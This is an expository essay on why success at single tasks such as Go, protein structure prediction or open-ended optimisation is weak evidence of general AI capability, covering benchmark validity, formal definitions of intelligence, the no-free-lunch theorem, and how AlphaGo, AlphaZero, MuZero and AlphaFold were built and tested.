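# Choosing AI capability tests that signal general intelligence rather than narrow skill: Go, protein folding and open-ended optimisation

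## What a capability test is supposed to show

A capability test is a task, or a set of tasks, whose score people use as evidence of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do more widely. The task may be a game, an exam, a scientific problem, or writing software that runs faster than any before it. The score measures only how well the system did on the task. It takes a further inference to conclude that the system is capable in general, meaning that it would do well across many unrelated kinds of task, including tasks its developers did not prepare for. That inference has failed in some famous cases. A specialist system, which its developers designed or trained for one task or family of tasks, can beat every human at that task and be useless for anything else.

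For people, it is reasonable to infer general intelligence from skill at a game like chess. Nobody is born knowing chess, as *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) points out, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using general faculties that could also have been used to learn many other things. The data support this up to a point. Meta-analyses described in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* found that chess players score half a standard deviation above non-players on cognitive ability (the average player outscores roughly 69 in 100 non-players), and that stronger players tend to have higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* raises the possibility that abler people are just more likely to take up the game and excel at it. This hardly matters for a test, because chess skill can indicate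 intelligence without causing it. But half a standard deviation is a moderate gap, so chess skill is only a rough guide to a person's general ability.

A machine can acquire skill in ways a person can't. Programmers can write knowledge of the game into it, or give it more practice than fits into a human lifetime. Chollet argues that with enough of either they can "buy" any level of skill at a task while the system remains poor at learning other things. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, even says that the researchers behind the chess computer Deep Blue, helped by a powerful machine, were the ones who defeated the champion Garry Kasparov. On that view, the match was decent evidence of the programmers' general intelligence rather than the machine's.

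### Chess, Go and the forecasts

The belief that playing chess is a sign of intelligence is much older than computers. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, traces it to before the Mechanical Turk, a chess automaton of 1770 with a human player hidden inside. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon published the first article on programming a computer to play chess. He argued that because people generally believe chess requires thinking, a machine that played it would force them either to admit that thinking can be mechanised or to narrow their concept of thinking. In 1973 Herbert Simon and William Chase wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

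Douglas Hofstadter predicted in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that there may be programs that can beat anyone at chess, but they "will be programs of general intelligence". He wrote that one of them might turn down a game because it was bored and would prefer to discuss poetry. Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*.

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov over six games, examining about 200 million positions a second. After an earlier version lost to Kasparov in 1996, Davis observed that the program could not answer questions as simple as "What is checkmate?" It could only produce a next move, though one of extraordinary quality.

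Hofstadter had assumed that the human route to championship chess was the only one. Davis thinks he was still right about something deeper, the ability to step outside a game and reason about it, which Kasparov had used in 1996 to find the machine's weaknesses. Davis may be right, but this ability did not win Kasparov the match a year later. Others were wrong only about the timing. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, admits that after the 1996 match he told an AI class that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players.

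Attention then moved to Go, which programs still played badly. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) quoted the astrophysicist Piet Hut's guess that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer", and added that such a victory would be a sign of AI becoming "as good as the real thing". David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, called brute-force search worthless for the game and said a program would have to play "smart like a person". In *AI as Sport* (1997), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, complained that chess programmers had spent decades breeding racing fruit flies when they should have been doing genetics. He thought Go would require what they had skipped, above all breaking a position into parts and analysing each separately. In The New York Times' *In an Ancient Game, Computing's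 Future* (2002), Fotland still said that a strong Go program would teach more than a strong chess program about making computers think like people. Hot Air's *The mystery of Go, the ancient game that computers still can't win* (May 2014) listed expert-level Go among AI's greatest unsolved riddles.

According to *Computer Go*, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, the top professional Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. The win over Lee came less than nineteen years after Hut's estimate that it would take a hundred. Two weeks after that match, Grace (2016) looked for tasks beyond the reach of AI and noted that beating a top Go player would have been an example "until recently".

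The Go forecasters were right about brute force but wrong about the date and about what the victory would mean. AlphaGo relied on neural networks that had learned to recognise promising moves and positions, so it acquired something like the pattern sense Fotland had called for, but it could still only play Go. The failed Go forecasts are more instructive than Hofstadter's failed chess prediction because the forecasters had named a missing ingredient more or less correctly, and engineers then built it for a single game.

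The forecasters expected machines to succeed later than they did and overestimated what success would mean. Both errors can come from believing that a task needs general intelligence, because someone who believes this will expect the task to stay unsolved until machines have general intelligence.

### Three example tasks

Go has few rules, but it is difficult because a game can continue in so many ways. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and try to enclose more territory than the opponent. The New York Times put the average choice at about 200 moves a turn, against 35 in chess, so four moves can unfold in about 1.6 billion ways in Go and 1.5 million in chess. It estimated that a computer as fast as Deep Blue, looking fourteen moves ahead and skipping unpromising lines, would have needed a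 year and a half for a single move. The computer would also have had no good way to evaluate the positions it reached. A chess program can start by counting material (a pawn is worth 1, a queen 9), but in Go a single stone can cause a large, safe-looking structure to be captured.

Protein structure prediction is a scientific problem with no opponent. A protein is a chain of amino acids, smaller molecules that come in twenty standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Reading the order of the amino acids is fairly cheap, but finding the shape by laboratory experiment can take months or years. The task is to compute the shape from the order alone, and researchers can check a prediction against a structure measured in a laboratory. AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, is the best-known specialist system for this task.

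In an open-ended optimisation task, a system has to improve a program or construction whose quality anyone can score but whose best possible score is unknown or out of reach. One example is making a program faster. The evaluator, the procedure that scores each attempt, runs the new version, checks that its output is still correct and times it. Another example is shortening a delivery route. A van that visits 20 addresses and returns to its depot can do so in about 2.4 billion billion different orders. Software can still find the shortest route at that size, but for a large fleet with time windows and traffic, planners usually settle for the best plan anyone has found. Such tasks have headroom, meaning that they leave room for scores above the best so far, including the best human score. They also have no answer key to memorise. A specialised system can still do them, though, and companies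 have long sold software that only plans routes.

"Open-ended" has other meanings. Researchers who study artificial evolution use it for a process that produces new kinds of things without end, as life on Earth has done. A program that spends years speeding up the same sorting routine is open-ended in the optimisation sense but may never produce anything novel in the evolutionary sense. Other writers apply the word to judgement tasks, such as essays or research plans, which experts have to assess because no quick automatic score exists. These tasks pose a different problem for a tester.

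### Four claims and the Levels of AGI grid

Someone who reports a high score may be claiming that a system matches people at the task, that it beats everyone at the task, that it is capable in general, or that it is both general and better than everyone. A Go match can settle only the first two claims, because even a lopsided win gives no evidence about the system's ability at other tasks.

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) turned this separation into a grid, with rows for levels of performance and columns for narrow and general systems. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The examples in the grid date from 2023, and the "none yet" entries were the authors' judgement at that time.

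| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | not applicable | calculator software | people doing piecework online |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none yet |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
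| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5, Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none yet |

In the table, AlphaGo and AlphaFold rank high in performance but are classed as narrow, while the chatbots of 2023 are classed as general despite being far weaker at their best tasks. To be rated general at a given level, a system must reach that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks to include or what share a system must pass, but they expect the share to be very high, though probably not 100%. Refuting a claim of generality is much easier, because it only requires finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot.

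The two columns are crude. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that the grid treats generality as either-or. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they proposed five degrees of generality. Such degrees might be useful for describing AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, a broader range than AlphaGo's but still far from general.

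The rows also depend on which humans define "human-level". The grid compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a follow-up from Google DeepMind, propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. An ordinary Go club member might rank in the middle of the first group and near the top of the second. Burnell and colleagues would also test ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition, rather than rely on a single decisive task. They would keep the problems private from developers and report a profile of strengths and weaknesses. They think even a system in the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions.

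Keeping the problems private matters because a developer who knows the test can design a system specifically for it. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, imagine an engineer who designs a robot for handball and badminton, the sports on the test, and then sees it fail at polo. They argue that evaluators should measure how widely and reliably a system performs instead of asking whether it has "intelligence". Measuring performance seems safer, even for readers who think intelligence is a real quality.

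### Construct validity

The problem with chess was poor construct validity, which is psychologists' term for how well a test measures the quality people say it measures. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts length, which a ruler measures directly, with qualities like reasoning, which have no direct measure. Someone testing for reasoning therefore has to argue that the score stands for it.

The same score on the bar exam, which law graduates must pass to practise in the United States, supports a weaker conclusion about a language model than about a person. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's remark that lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. The exam works tolerably well for people because a candidate who passes has usually spent years in law school and learned much that the exam does not test.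 A language model may pass after training on a great deal of similar text, without being able to manage a client or a case.

Many AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, rest on weak arguments of this kind. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. About a fifth of the benchmark articles did not define what they were measuring, and nearly half of the definitions in the rest were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, and fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks.

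One way to check a test's validity is to see whether it agrees more with tests of the same ability than with tests of different abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied this check to 56 benchmarks and found that model rankings agreed as strongly between benchmarks labelled with different abilities as between those labelled with the same one. This is a problem for anyone who wants to measure reasoning separately from knowledge. The implication for measuring general capability is ambiguous, since the same pattern would appear if some models were better than others at nearly everything.

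Whether a test is valid depends on the conclusion someone draws from it. A match against Lee Sedol is an excellent test of Go, but it fails as a test of general capability on both coverage and prediction. It samples only one task, and AlphaGo's result gave no grounds for expecting it to do anything else well. The same two objections apply to a system that writes a faster sorting routine, until it has also succeeded at unrelated tasks that nobody prepared it for.

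## What one task can and cannot prove in theory

### The likelihood ratio

Passing a single task is evidence of general capability only to the extent that generally capable systems pass it more often than specialist systems do. The likelihood ratio is the first pass rate divided by the second. If the two rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and a pass is not evidence of general capability, however hard people find the task.

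How much a pass raises the probability that a system is general depends on how often specialists pass, as an invented example shows. Suppose a tester thinks a new system has a 10% chance of being generally capable and is otherwise a specialist. General systems pass the test 90% of the time and specialists 5%. Among 1,000 such systems, 100 are general, of which 90 pass, and 900 are specialists, of which 45 pass. So 90 of the 135 systems that pass are general, and a pass raises the probability from 10% to 67%. Now suppose somebody works out how to build a specialist for the test, and the specialists' pass rate rises to 60%. Then 540 specialists pass alongside the same 90 general systems, and a pass raises the probability only to 14%. The likelihood ratio has fallen from 18 to 1.5, even though the task and the score are the same.

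In 1997 nobody knew how to build a specialist program that could beat a top Go professional, and forecasters in effect put the pass rate for such programs near zero. But that rate has to cover methods nobody has invented yet, including those developers will invent because the test is famous, so any estimate of it is always partly a guess about future engineering.

Failing a test can still be informative after passing it has become weak evidence. In the first version of the example, 10 general systems and 855 specialists fail, so a fail cuts the probability that a system is general from 10% to about 1%. Once the specialist method exists, 10 general systems and 360 specialists fail, and a fail still cuts the probability to about 3%. Failure is strong evidence here because general systems rarely fail the test. It is much weaker when the task is so hard that they usually do. If general systems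 succeed 20% of the time and specialists 1%, a pass raises the probability to 69%, but a fail lowers it only to 8%. Many open-ended optimisation tasks are probably this hard. A system that cannot beat the best known program may be weak, or that program may already be close to perfect.

Passing several tasks is stronger evidence than passing one, provided the tasks are different enough. Two tests with a likelihood ratio of 18 each would have a combined ratio of 324 and raise the probability that a system is general from 10% to 97%, but only if a specialist that passes the first is no more likely than other specialists to pass the second. Chess and shogi don't meet that condition because AlphaZero's method works for both.

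Chollet takes a harder line, writing that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless X itself consists of acquiring skills across a broad range of tasks. This seems right as a claim about proof but is too strong as a claim about evidence. A single task with a ratio of 18 would be well worth running, although it would be hard to know that the ratio was 18.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

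The calculation above takes for granted that "generally capable" means something definite. The best-known attempt to define it mathematically comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. Their informal version is that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

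- π (pi) is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. It sends the agent observations and a reward, which is a number showing how well things are going.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
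- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of description halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the weighted total, the agent's universal intelligence.

Some environments must count more than others, because nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Their example is the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone continues it with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and continues with 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, so they already reward using Occam's razor.

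Because V cannot exceed 1, perfect performance in a single environment adds at most 2^(−K(μ)) to the total. If the shortest description of chess took 1,000 bits (a made-up figure), perfect chess would add less than 10^(−301). Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue's universal intelligence is very low, below that of a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, picks the best-looking action 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. The crude program can pick up simple regularities in almost any environment, while Deep Blue would be useless even at chess with altered rules until people reprogrammed it.

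Legg and Hutter acknowledge that no program can compute K exactly. The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason for them, and Chollet rejects a single absolute scale because he thinks people can measure intelligence meaningfully only over tasks that matter to people. Someone who cares about human work would not choose weights that put a table of past rewards above Deep Blue merely because the table copes with toy environments. But a system that can do only one task still gets a low total under any weighting in which no single task counts for much.

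### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, asked what happens when every problem counts equally. They considered search algorithms, which look for the best candidate in a finite set by trying candidates one at a time and seeing their scores. A problem, in this setting, is any assignment of scores to candidates. They proved that all search algorithms perform equally well on average over every possible problem, provided that repeat visits to the same candidate don't count. In symbols, for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

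Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), summed over every problem f

where m is the number of candidates tried, d is the list of scores found, and P is the probability of finding that list.

Averaged over all problems, an algorithm that climbs towards higher scores is no better at finding the maximum than one that heads downhill, and neither beats picking at random. For example, three closed boxes that each contain a coin or nothing have eight possible arrangements. If the first box turns out to hold a coin, four arrangements remain, and the second box holds a coin in two of them, as does the third. The other two boxes are also equally likely to hold a coin if the first is empty, so no rule for choosing the next box can beat any other. The same reasoning applies with millions of candidates.

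Wolpert and Macready concluded from this that comparing algorithms on a few sample problems shows only how they behave on a narrow range of problems, and that readers should be very wary of extending the results to others. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines one scientist who picks whichever method did best on held-out data and another who picks whichever did worst. Over all possible problems, the second scientist does as well as the first. People still prefer the first scientist's approach, so they are relying on an assumption about which problems the world contains.

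The theorem doesn't imply that general capability is impossible, because its average gives equal weight to every assignment of scores, and hardly any of those assignments resemble a problem anyone has. According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all algorithms tie on average over a class of equally likely problems if and only if reshuffling the scores among the candidates of any problem in the class always gives another problem in the class. They argue that the classes people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy this condition. Delivery routes don't satisfy it, because swapping two neighbouring stops usually changes a route's length only a little, and reassigning the lengths at random among the routes would almost never produce a set that matches a real map. An algorithm that exploits the similarity in length between such routes can therefore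 beat random search on every map of practical interest.

Real problems in different fields may also share structure. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, took tables of data on clicks, airline delays and other subjects, rearranged them into images, and fed them to neural networks designed for pictures. The tables had no spatial structure, yet the networks fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones. The language model GPT-3 strongly favoured simple number sequences over complex ones, and even untrained models of the same design tended to do the same. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data are mostly simple in the Kolmogorov sense, that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns, and that one kind of model can therefore do well in many fields. Their experiments concern learning from data rather than optimisation,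 so extending the argument to search is reasonable but goes beyond what they tested. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues more broadly that the world is "massively structured", and that a theorem which ignores this structure would imply that general intelligence is futile, contrary to experience.

Wolpert accepts that real problems are not uniformly distributed, and says he never claimed they were. He adds that knowing this is not enough to choose an algorithm. An algorithm does well when it is aligned with the problems it meets, and somebody has to show that it is. For capability tests, this means that a claim of generality needs a stated range of problems, because a system can be general over the problems people care about without being general over all conceivable ones.

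People themselves are general only in that limited sense. Chollet points out that they can easily find nearly the shortest tour through a small number of points on a map. When asked for the longest tour instead, they do worse than one of the simplest rules, always going to the farthest remaining point.

### Chollet's formula and the price of skill

Legg and Hutter's formula credits an agent for the rewards it collects and charges it nothing for knowledge its designers built in. Chollet makes that charge the centre of his definition. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains on new tasks for the prior knowledge and experience it uses. With some weights left out, each task contributes

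(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks.

Skill is the system's score on the task after training. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the test solution not already supplied by the untrained system and the simplest program that does perfectly in training. If that program also passes the test, the difficulty is 0 and the task contributes nothing. Priors are the share of the solution already present in the system before training. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training.

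Suppose two hypothetical systems both reach a skill of 0.9 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.2 and the second 0.8. The first scores (0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 1.5, and the second scores (0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 + 0.8) = 0.5. An ordinary leaderboard would show them as tied, but the formula rates the first three times as high as the second.

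Chollet argues that developers can raise a system's skill at a task by giving it more data. His argument uses a hypothetical table that stores situations from a video game with a good action for each. For a new situation, the table looks up the most similar stored one and repeats its action. A game can supply unlimited practice, so developers can keep filling the table until it plays as well as they like, but it never gets better at anything else. His real-world example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play in the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. When OpenAI opened it to the public, players below champion level found ways to beat it reliably within days. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

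The same suspicion applies to an optimisation task whose evaluator scores each attempt in a fraction of a second. A system can then make millions of attempts, and a good final result may be due more to their number than to the quality of any of them.

Chollet's terms depend on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly. He instead advises testers to use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, to state what prior knowledge the tasks assume, and to avoid tasks for which developers can generate practice material at will. He designed his puzzle test, ARC, with these rules in mind.

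A system trained on an enormous amount of data might handle nearly everything people bring to it and still rate poorly for learning efficiency. Someone deciding whether to rely on that system would reasonably call it generally capable. Efficiency matters to that person mainly as a guide to how the system will handle tasks outside its training data, where scores on familiar tasks help least.

### Separating generality from capability

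Both definitions combine breadth and strength into one number. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G.*, separates them. In his opening example, two imaginary agents attempt five tasks. One agent scores 0.85, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.75, and the other scores 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Both average 0.8, but the first seems more general because it does well on every task. However, low variation in an agent's scores is not a sound measure of generality when some tasks are harder than others, because any normal agent does worse on hard tasks.

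So he arranges the tasks by difficulty, h, and asks what share of the tasks at each difficulty the agent can do acceptably. Call that share ψ(h). Then

capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − capability²)

generality = 1 ÷ spread

Capability is the area under the curve of an agent's success rate plotted against task difficulty. Spread is zero when the agent succeeds at every task up to some difficulty and fails all harder ones. It grows as the agent fails easy tasks while succeeding at hard ones.

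Two imaginary systems, a generalist and a specialist, can have the same capability but very different generality. The generalist does every task up to difficulty 5 and none above. Its capability is 5 and its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0, so its generality is infinite. The specialist can do only the one task in five that falls in its own field, but it does those at every difficulty up to 25. Its capability is also 0.2 × 25 = 5, but its spread is √(125 − 25) = 10, so its generality is 1/10 = 0.1. A tester who looked only at the hardest task each system could do would score the specialist five times as high as the generalist.

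Under this definition, a perfectly general agent that solves a task of a given difficulty also solves every easier one. When a system achieves a spectacular result, people want to infer that it must also be able to do simpler things. That inference is valid for a system already known to be general, so it can't be used to establish that the system is general.

Under this definition, a system can in principle become more capable without becoming less general. Hernández-Orallo plots two agents with the same generality, 3.98, and capabilities of 10.50 and 14.51. The weak point is the difficulty scale, because ranking the tasks differently would give the same machine a different generality. A ranking based on what people find hard, for example, would put arithmetic with ten-digit numbers above recognising a cup.

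### Is open-endedness or generality the right target?

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) that what matters is whether a system can keep discovering things. They call a system open-ended to an observer if its output is both novel and learnable. Output is novel if, however much the observer has learned, something harder to predict will come later. It is learnable if the observer gets better at predicting what comes next as they see more. Television static is not novel, because the viewer eventually learns that it is only noise. A television that keeps jumping to arbitrary channels is not learnable, because earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

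"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" argues that a superhuman intelligence must be capable of open-ended invention. People accumulate knowledge and technology this way, both individually and as societies, and a superhuman intelligence must by definition do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. The paper adds that a model trained on a fixed body of data is not open-ended to anyone who could model that data, because its output would eventually stop surprising them.

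The best objection comes from AlphaGo, one of Hughes and colleagues' own examples. As AlphaGo trained, it kept producing strategies that surprised expert players, who got better by studying them. Hughes and colleagues therefore count it as open-ended, but agree that its superhuman intelligence is narrow. So open-endedness may be necessary for general superhuman capability, but it is not sufficient. In terms of the likelihood ratio, a system that never produces anything new probably lacks general superhuman capability, but one that keeps producing novelties in a single field could easily be a specialist.

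An open-ended task can also stop producing new abilities. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that learns games in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its gains in new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. A task that leaves room for improvement today may leave none once a system nears the best possible score.

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, think generality is the wrong goal. In their view, people are specialists in the tasks that mattered for survival and overlook their own blind spots. They argue that even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is not good at chess by the standard of computers. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem and argue that a system with limited resources does best by concentrating them, as AlphaFold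 did on proteins. In place of artificial general intelligence they propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

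The reply is true but doesn't seem to answer the objection. Almost all the problems outside that small set are the patternless ones that make up most of the no-free-lunch average, and nobody needs to solve them. The practical half of their case is stronger. On a fixed budget, a system devoted to one task will often beat a broader system at that task. If so, a record score can be evidence against generality. Suppose again that the system has a 10% chance of being general, and that specialists reach the record level 60% of the time and general systems 30%. A record score then lowers the probability that the system is general to about 5%.

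The disagreement matters less for choosing tests than it first appears, because testing for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence would also require a broad range of unfamiliar tasks. Seeing a system adapt quickly to one new task cannot establish that it adapts quickly to new tasks in general. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which tasks are useful enough to include.

### Six candidate criteria

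These arguments suggest six properties that would make success at a task better evidence of general capability. They are only candidates, because the theory doesn't settle how much each one matters. A single task is also unlikely to have all six. Open-ended optimisation tasks, for example, usually do well on the fourth and badly on the sixth.

1. No specialist system can pass. This is what keeps the likelihood ratio high, although in practice a tester can only know that nobody has built such a specialist yet.
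2. The human contribution is small. If people chose the problem, represented it in a convenient form, wrote the evaluator, designed the search, gave hints and picked out the best outputs, much of the credit belongs to them.
3. The task is unfamiliar to both the system and its developers. Otherwise training data or built-in knowledge may account for the score.
4. The task has headroom. A test on which the best people already get full marks cannot distinguish a system that equals them from one that surpasses them.
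5. Success comes with transfer, meaning that the same system also succeeds at different tasks without its developers rebuilding it for each one.
6. The system can succeed without quick automatic feedback. When it cannot check millions of attempts against an evaluator, it has to judge for itself which ideas are worth pursuing.

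## Matches and blind trials in Go and protein structure prediction

The AlphaGo matches and the AlphaFold trials were cleaner experiments than most capability tests. AlphaGo faced an opponent who was trying to beat it, and AlphaFold had to predict structures that nobody had yet published, so neither system could have succeeded by memorising answers. Hardly anyone doubts that both could do what they appeared to do. Their methods explain why specialist systems were enough to succeed at these tasks.

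### From AlphaGo to MuZero

AlphaGo had a neural network for each of Go's two difficulties, the number of possible moves and the lack of a simple way to judge a position. According to Google's *AlphaGo*, the policy network selected the next move and the value network predicted the winner. DeepMind first trained the program on 30 million moves from games between human experts, until it could predict the expert's move 57% of the time. The previous record was 44%. A program that only imitated experts would be unlikely to beat the best of them, so AlphaGo then played thousands of games against itself. Reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, made the moves that led to wins more likely.

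During a match the networks guided a Monte Carlo tree search. The program followed a line of play from the current position, preferring moves that the policy network rated highly, that had turned out well so far or that it had seldom tried. When it reached a position it had not examined, it estimated who would win, partly with the value network and partly by quickly playing the game to the end. It added the estimate to a running average for every move along the line, then started again from the current position. After thousands of these passes it played the move it had explored most often.

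AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul in March 2016, losing only the fourth. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone that professional commentators at first took for a mistake. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later the stone proved to be exactly where AlphaGo needed it. With only five games, AlphaGo would have won at least four about 19% of the time even if the two players had been equally strong. The match alone was only moderate evidence that the program was the stronger player, but later results removed the doubt.

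DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. It learned without any human games, starting with random moves and playing only against itself. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee Sedol. It took 21 days to reach the level of the version that beat Ke Jie, and 40 to pass every earlier version.

AlphaGo Zero had a single network that proposed moves and predicted the winner. After each game, training adjusted the network to reduce this error (leaving out a small term that keeps the network's internal weights from growing too large):

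error = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a), summed over the legal moves a

Here z is the result of the game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's prediction of it. π(a) is the share of the search's effort that went to move a, and p(a) is the probability the network gave that move before the search began. The network learned to predict what a search would find. Its better predictions improved the next search, which in turn produced better data for training the network.

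This loop is not specific to Go. In December 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* introduced AlphaZero, which received only the rules of chess, shogi or Go. Within 24 hours it reached a superhuman level in all three games, and it beat a champion program in each. However, AlphaZero trained a separate network for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

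Whether AlphaZero showed transfer therefore depends on what counts as the system. The trained Go network is as narrow as AlphaGo was. The learning algorithm is broader, since DeepMind did not have to redesign it for each game. It is still limited to two-player games in which both players can see the full state of the game, and people have to supply the rules.

MuZero loosened the last restriction by searching ahead without consulting the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how the program turned the board or screen into an internal summary, learned to predict how each possible action would change that summary, and searched through those predictions. It kept superhuman strength at the three board games and set a new standard on a collection of Atari video games, which look nothing like Go. But MuZero still learned by playing the real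 games a great many times, so it needed a program that ran them.

### How CASP tests a prediction

The test for protein structure prediction is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. According to The Decoder, John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded it in 1994, and it has run every two years since. As CASP (2026) explains, laboratories tell the organisers about structures they are close to solving, and the organisers release only the amino-acid sequences. Research groups submit predicted structures, which independent assessors compare with the measured ones once those are available. In 2024 more than 100 groups submitted over 120,000 predictions for more than 150 targets. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who helped to assess the 2020 round, call the trial doubly blind in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, because competitors can't see the answers and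 assessors don't know whose predictions they are judging.

The usual score is GDT_TS, from "global distance test". A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and counts how many amino acids are close to where they should be. With P₁ as the percentage that lie within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), P₂ as the percentage within 2, and so on,

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

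A prediction that places 60% of the amino acids within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 90% within 4 and 98% within 8 scores 82. Because the score uses several distances, one badly placed loop does not ruin the score of an otherwise good model. A perfect score requires every amino acid to be within 1 ångström.

In CASP14, the 2020 round, AlphaFold 2 averaged 88 across 96 targets, according to *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*. That score corresponds to a typical error of about 1.5 ångströms along the protein's backbone, roughly the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports that nearly two-thirds of the predictions were comparable in quality to laboratory structures.

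CASP ranks groups by z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a prediction lies above the average for its target. AlphaFold 2 averaged 2.65 per target, for a total of 244.0, and the next group averaged 1.00, for a total of 92.1. A lead of that size over 145 rivals, on answers that nobody could look up, is far better evidence of skill than a five-game match. It is no better as evidence of breadth, because every competitor knows years ahead what kind of problem is coming.

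### What AlphaFold 2 drew on

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* describes two older approaches to the problem. One simulates the physical forces that fold the chain, which has proved impractical even for moderately sized proteins. The other uses evidence from evolution, and most of AlphaFold 2's success comes from it.

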